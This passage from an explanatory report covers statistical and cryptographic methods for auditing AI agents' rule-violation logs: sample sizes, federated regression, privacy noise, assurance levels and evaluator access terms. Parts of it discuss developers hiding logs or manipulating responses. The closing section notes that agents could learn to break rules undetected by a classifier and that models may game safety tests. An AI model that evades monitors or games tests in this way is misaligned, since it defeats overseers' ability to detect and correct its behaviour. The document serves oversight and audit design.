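A missing log does not prove that anyone hid it. If accidents destroy 5% of the logs, an auditor who checks 300 runs will find about 15 logs missing even at an honest developer, and a few hidden violations would not stand out among them. The auditor then has to investigate the missing runs through other records, as in the earlier example with 200 missing runs. A developer that wants to be cleared therefore has a reason to store its logs reliably.

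### How many logs to read

To estimate a rate p to within d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p)/d²

randomly chosen logs. For a rate of 2.9% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 4,300. The total number of runs hardly matters, so the same sample would do for a developer with 100 million.

| What the auditor estimates | Logs to read |
|---|---|
| Overall rate, within 0.5 points | 4,300 |
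| The same, also using the classifier's labels for all runs | 2,500 |
| The same, reading 22% flagged and 78% passed logs | 1,400 |
| Rate for short runs (1%), within 0.5 points | 1,500 short ones |
| Rate for long runs (20%), within 2 points | 1,500 long ones |
| Overall rate, within 0.1 points | About 100,000 |

At an hour per log, 4,300 logs would take one person about two working years, and 1,400 would take about eight months. Some agents' logs run to millions of tokens, so an hour may be too little. An auditor could have a language model read the logs first, but would then have to correct for its errors, as with any other classifier.

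Random sampling also partly solves the problem of agents that fail together. If violations come in bursts of 100, an auditor who samples last quarter's runs at random still gets a valid interval for that quarter's violation rate, because the draw doesn't depend on which runs failed together. The bursts only make it harder to predict the next quarter's rate.

### Sending the model to the logs

Some logs are too sensitive to leave the developer's servers. The auditor can still fit a model to them by sending code and receiving sums. For a logistic model with coefficients β, the two things the auditor needs are the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood, and the information matrix, which is its curvature:

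score for feature j = sum over all runs of (Y − p) × xⱼ

information for features j and k = sum over all runs of p × (1 − p) × xⱼ × xₖ

Here Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, p is the chance of a violation at the current guess for β, and xⱼ is the value of feature j. The auditor sends a guess, the developer's server returns the sums, and the auditor calculates the next guess as

new β = β + (information matrix)⁻¹ × score.

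They repeat this until the score is zero. The estimates are then identical to those the auditor would get from the raw logs, and inverting the last information matrix gives their covariance matrix. With 20 features and an intercept, each round returns 21 scores and 231 distinct entries of the information matrix, whereas a full table of 20 yes/no features would have over a million cells.

Several developers can take part if each returns its own sums and the auditor adds them up. In the earlier rare-event example, adding two developers' scores gives the correct rate of 0.30%, whereas weighting their rates by their standard errors gave 0.17%.

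Medical researchers use DataSHIELD, open-source software for studies that cannot pool patients' records. Each hospital keeps its data on its own server, which returns only summaries. The software can block requests for tables with very few records in a cell, or for models with too many parameters for the number of records.

The same approach works for Cox regression. Each violation adds to the score the value of x for that run minus the weighted average of x among all runs still going. In the earlier example with six runs, a first guess that internet access has no effect gives a score of (1 − 2/6) + (0 − 1/4) = 0.42 and an information of 0.41. The next guess for β is therefore 1.02, so access multiplies the hazard by 2.8. One more round changes that multiplier to 2.45, the maximum likelihood estimate. If several developers take part, they need to return only these totals when each has its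 own baseline hazard, but if the model gives them all the same baseline, each has to send sums for every time at which a violation happened, which reveals more.

None of this shows that the developer ran the code on all the logs, that the labels are right, or that the developer reported the numbers the code produced. An auditor could test the arithmetic by buying some runs as an ordinary customer, recording what happened in them, and asking the developer for that account's totals. This would catch careless counting, but a developer that recognised the account could treat it differently.

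### Working on the premises and proving the arithmetic

An auditor who reads logs at the developer's offices can check things the summary statistics don't show, including whether flagged runs were violations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then depend on those summaries being accurate. Even on site, the auditor still needs an independent list of runs to establish that the logs are complete.

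Cryptography can remove the need to trust the developer's arithmetic. Each day, the developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from that day's logs. Changing any log afterwards would change the code, so the auditor could detect it. The developer can later publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the committed logs, that running a stated program on them produced the published figure. In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented a system of this kind for auditing a model and its training data while keeping both secret.

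Such a proof covers only what happens after the commitment. If an agent has faked an entry, or the developer never saved a log, the figure will be wrong even though the proof is valid. Proving a calculation also takes far more computing than doing it, so proofs are more practical for adding up labels than for running a language model over a million logs. The best use of commitments may be the simplest, which is to fix the list of runs before the auditor draws a sample.

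### What privacy noise does to small counts

Even totals can expose individuals. If an auditor asks for the number of violations among all customers and then among all but one, the difference is that customer's total. Developers can prevent this with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published figure. The amount of noise depends on a number ε. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

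The usual method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × m/ε, where m is the most that one person can add to the count. With ε = 1, noise that protects a single run has a standard deviation of 1.4. To protect customers who may each have up to 100 runs, the developer needs noise with a standard deviation of 141.

| True number of violations | Noise when protecting one run | Noise when protecting a customer with up to 100 runs |
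|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 0.005% of the count | 0.5% |
| 290 | 0.5% | 49% |
| 7 | 20% | 20 times the count |

The noise barely affects the overall violation rate but can hide rare and serious events. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs, and with the larger amount of noise nobody could tell seven from zero. Developers should report such events individually and add noise only to tables of common ones. Each extra table published from the same runs also weakens the privacy guarantee, so keeping the same overall guarantee across ten tables requires about ten times as much noise in each.

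Analysts can allow for noise in the likelihood if they know its distribution, so the developer should publish ε and m. It should also leave negative counts as they are. If it replaces them with zero, a row with no violations will show 50 on average under the larger amount of noise, and 20 such rows will add about 1,000 false violations to the total. Some statistical offices hide small counts instead of adding noise, printing "fewer than ten". The auditor can treat such a count as interval-censored, so its likelihood is the total probability of the counts from zero to nine.

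### Can more data make up for less access?

Developers may prefer to give auditors more logs or queries instead of access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far logs and queries can replace that access. They trained neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, their measure of computing power. Access ranged from the model's answer alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate numbers it calculates before answering.

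In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe query each one four to 100 times. With medium-sized or large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers explain that the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs.

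Another task had nearly the opposite result. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The probe had to spot these answers, using up to 1,400 queries to each of 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by how often it ranked a random manipulated response above a random honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. When the probe had only yes/no predictions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first another 0.05.

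They also tested whether probes could detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the average with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, and more data often made it slightly worse.

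A violation rate is also an average of outcomes, so an auditor who trusts the records should probably ask for more logs before asking to see inside the model. If the auditor suspects that the developer has altered the records, the problem is closer to the manipulation task, and a longer table of yes/no outcomes may not help. This comparison is only suggestive, because Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs. Their small classifiers had five inputs each, and their probes learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have. Some of their charts also show the best of 64 attempts on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination.

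### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best auditing practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. The second, which they consider a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth and highest level, an auditor could rule out deception large enough to matter. They judge the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

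With an independent list of runs and random samples it drew itself, the auditor would rely less on the company's statements, so these measures fit the second level well. They would not reach the fourth level, because a determined developer could run agents on computers that aren't on any of the auditor's lists.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop holding. The spreadsheet could show when last quarter's estimate of a violation rate no longer applies, for example because the share of long runs has tripled or the developer has changed the classifier.

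### METR's terms and the developers' objections

Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October 2026, a developer can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that the developer did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms applied to METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information.

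Under these terms, readers can learn that evidence is missing, but they can't recalculate anything. The developer can also still remove denominators. With the spreadsheet, outsiders could recalculate a violation rate, but they could rely on the result only if an auditor had checked the developer's entries against an independent list of runs and a random sample of logs.

Developers' strongest objection is commercial secrecy, which can apply even to simple counts. The number of runs each week shows how fast a business is growing, and publishing only a rate and its standard error doesn't hide it. From a rate of 2.9% and a standard error of 0.0168 percentage points, anyone can calculate that there were about a million runs. To avoid this, the auditor can see the full counts in confidence but publish an estimate from a random sample of 4,300 logs. The standard error then depends on the sample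 size, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about the total.

Secrets can also leak from the auditor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename and letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Running the auditor's code where the developer keeps the logs is less risky than giving the auditor a copy, because the raw text never leaves the developer.

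Cost is another obstacle, but reading 4,300 logs would cost a small fraction of the budgets for independent evaluation, even if it took a specialist two years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Those budgets pay for far more than counting violations, including tests of models and safeguards.

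Anthropic also points out that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. One such claim would be "Fewer than 3% of customers' runs last quarter broke a rule", which the samples described above could test.

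Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may be training their models to game the existing tests. Training could also make a published violation rate misleading. If a developer trains its agents until the classifier stops flagging them, the agents may learn to break rules in ways the classifier misses, and the published rate will fall while the true rate does not. The auditor would therefore have to read a new random sample of the logs the classifier passed every quarter, even if the classifier seemed accurate the quarter before.
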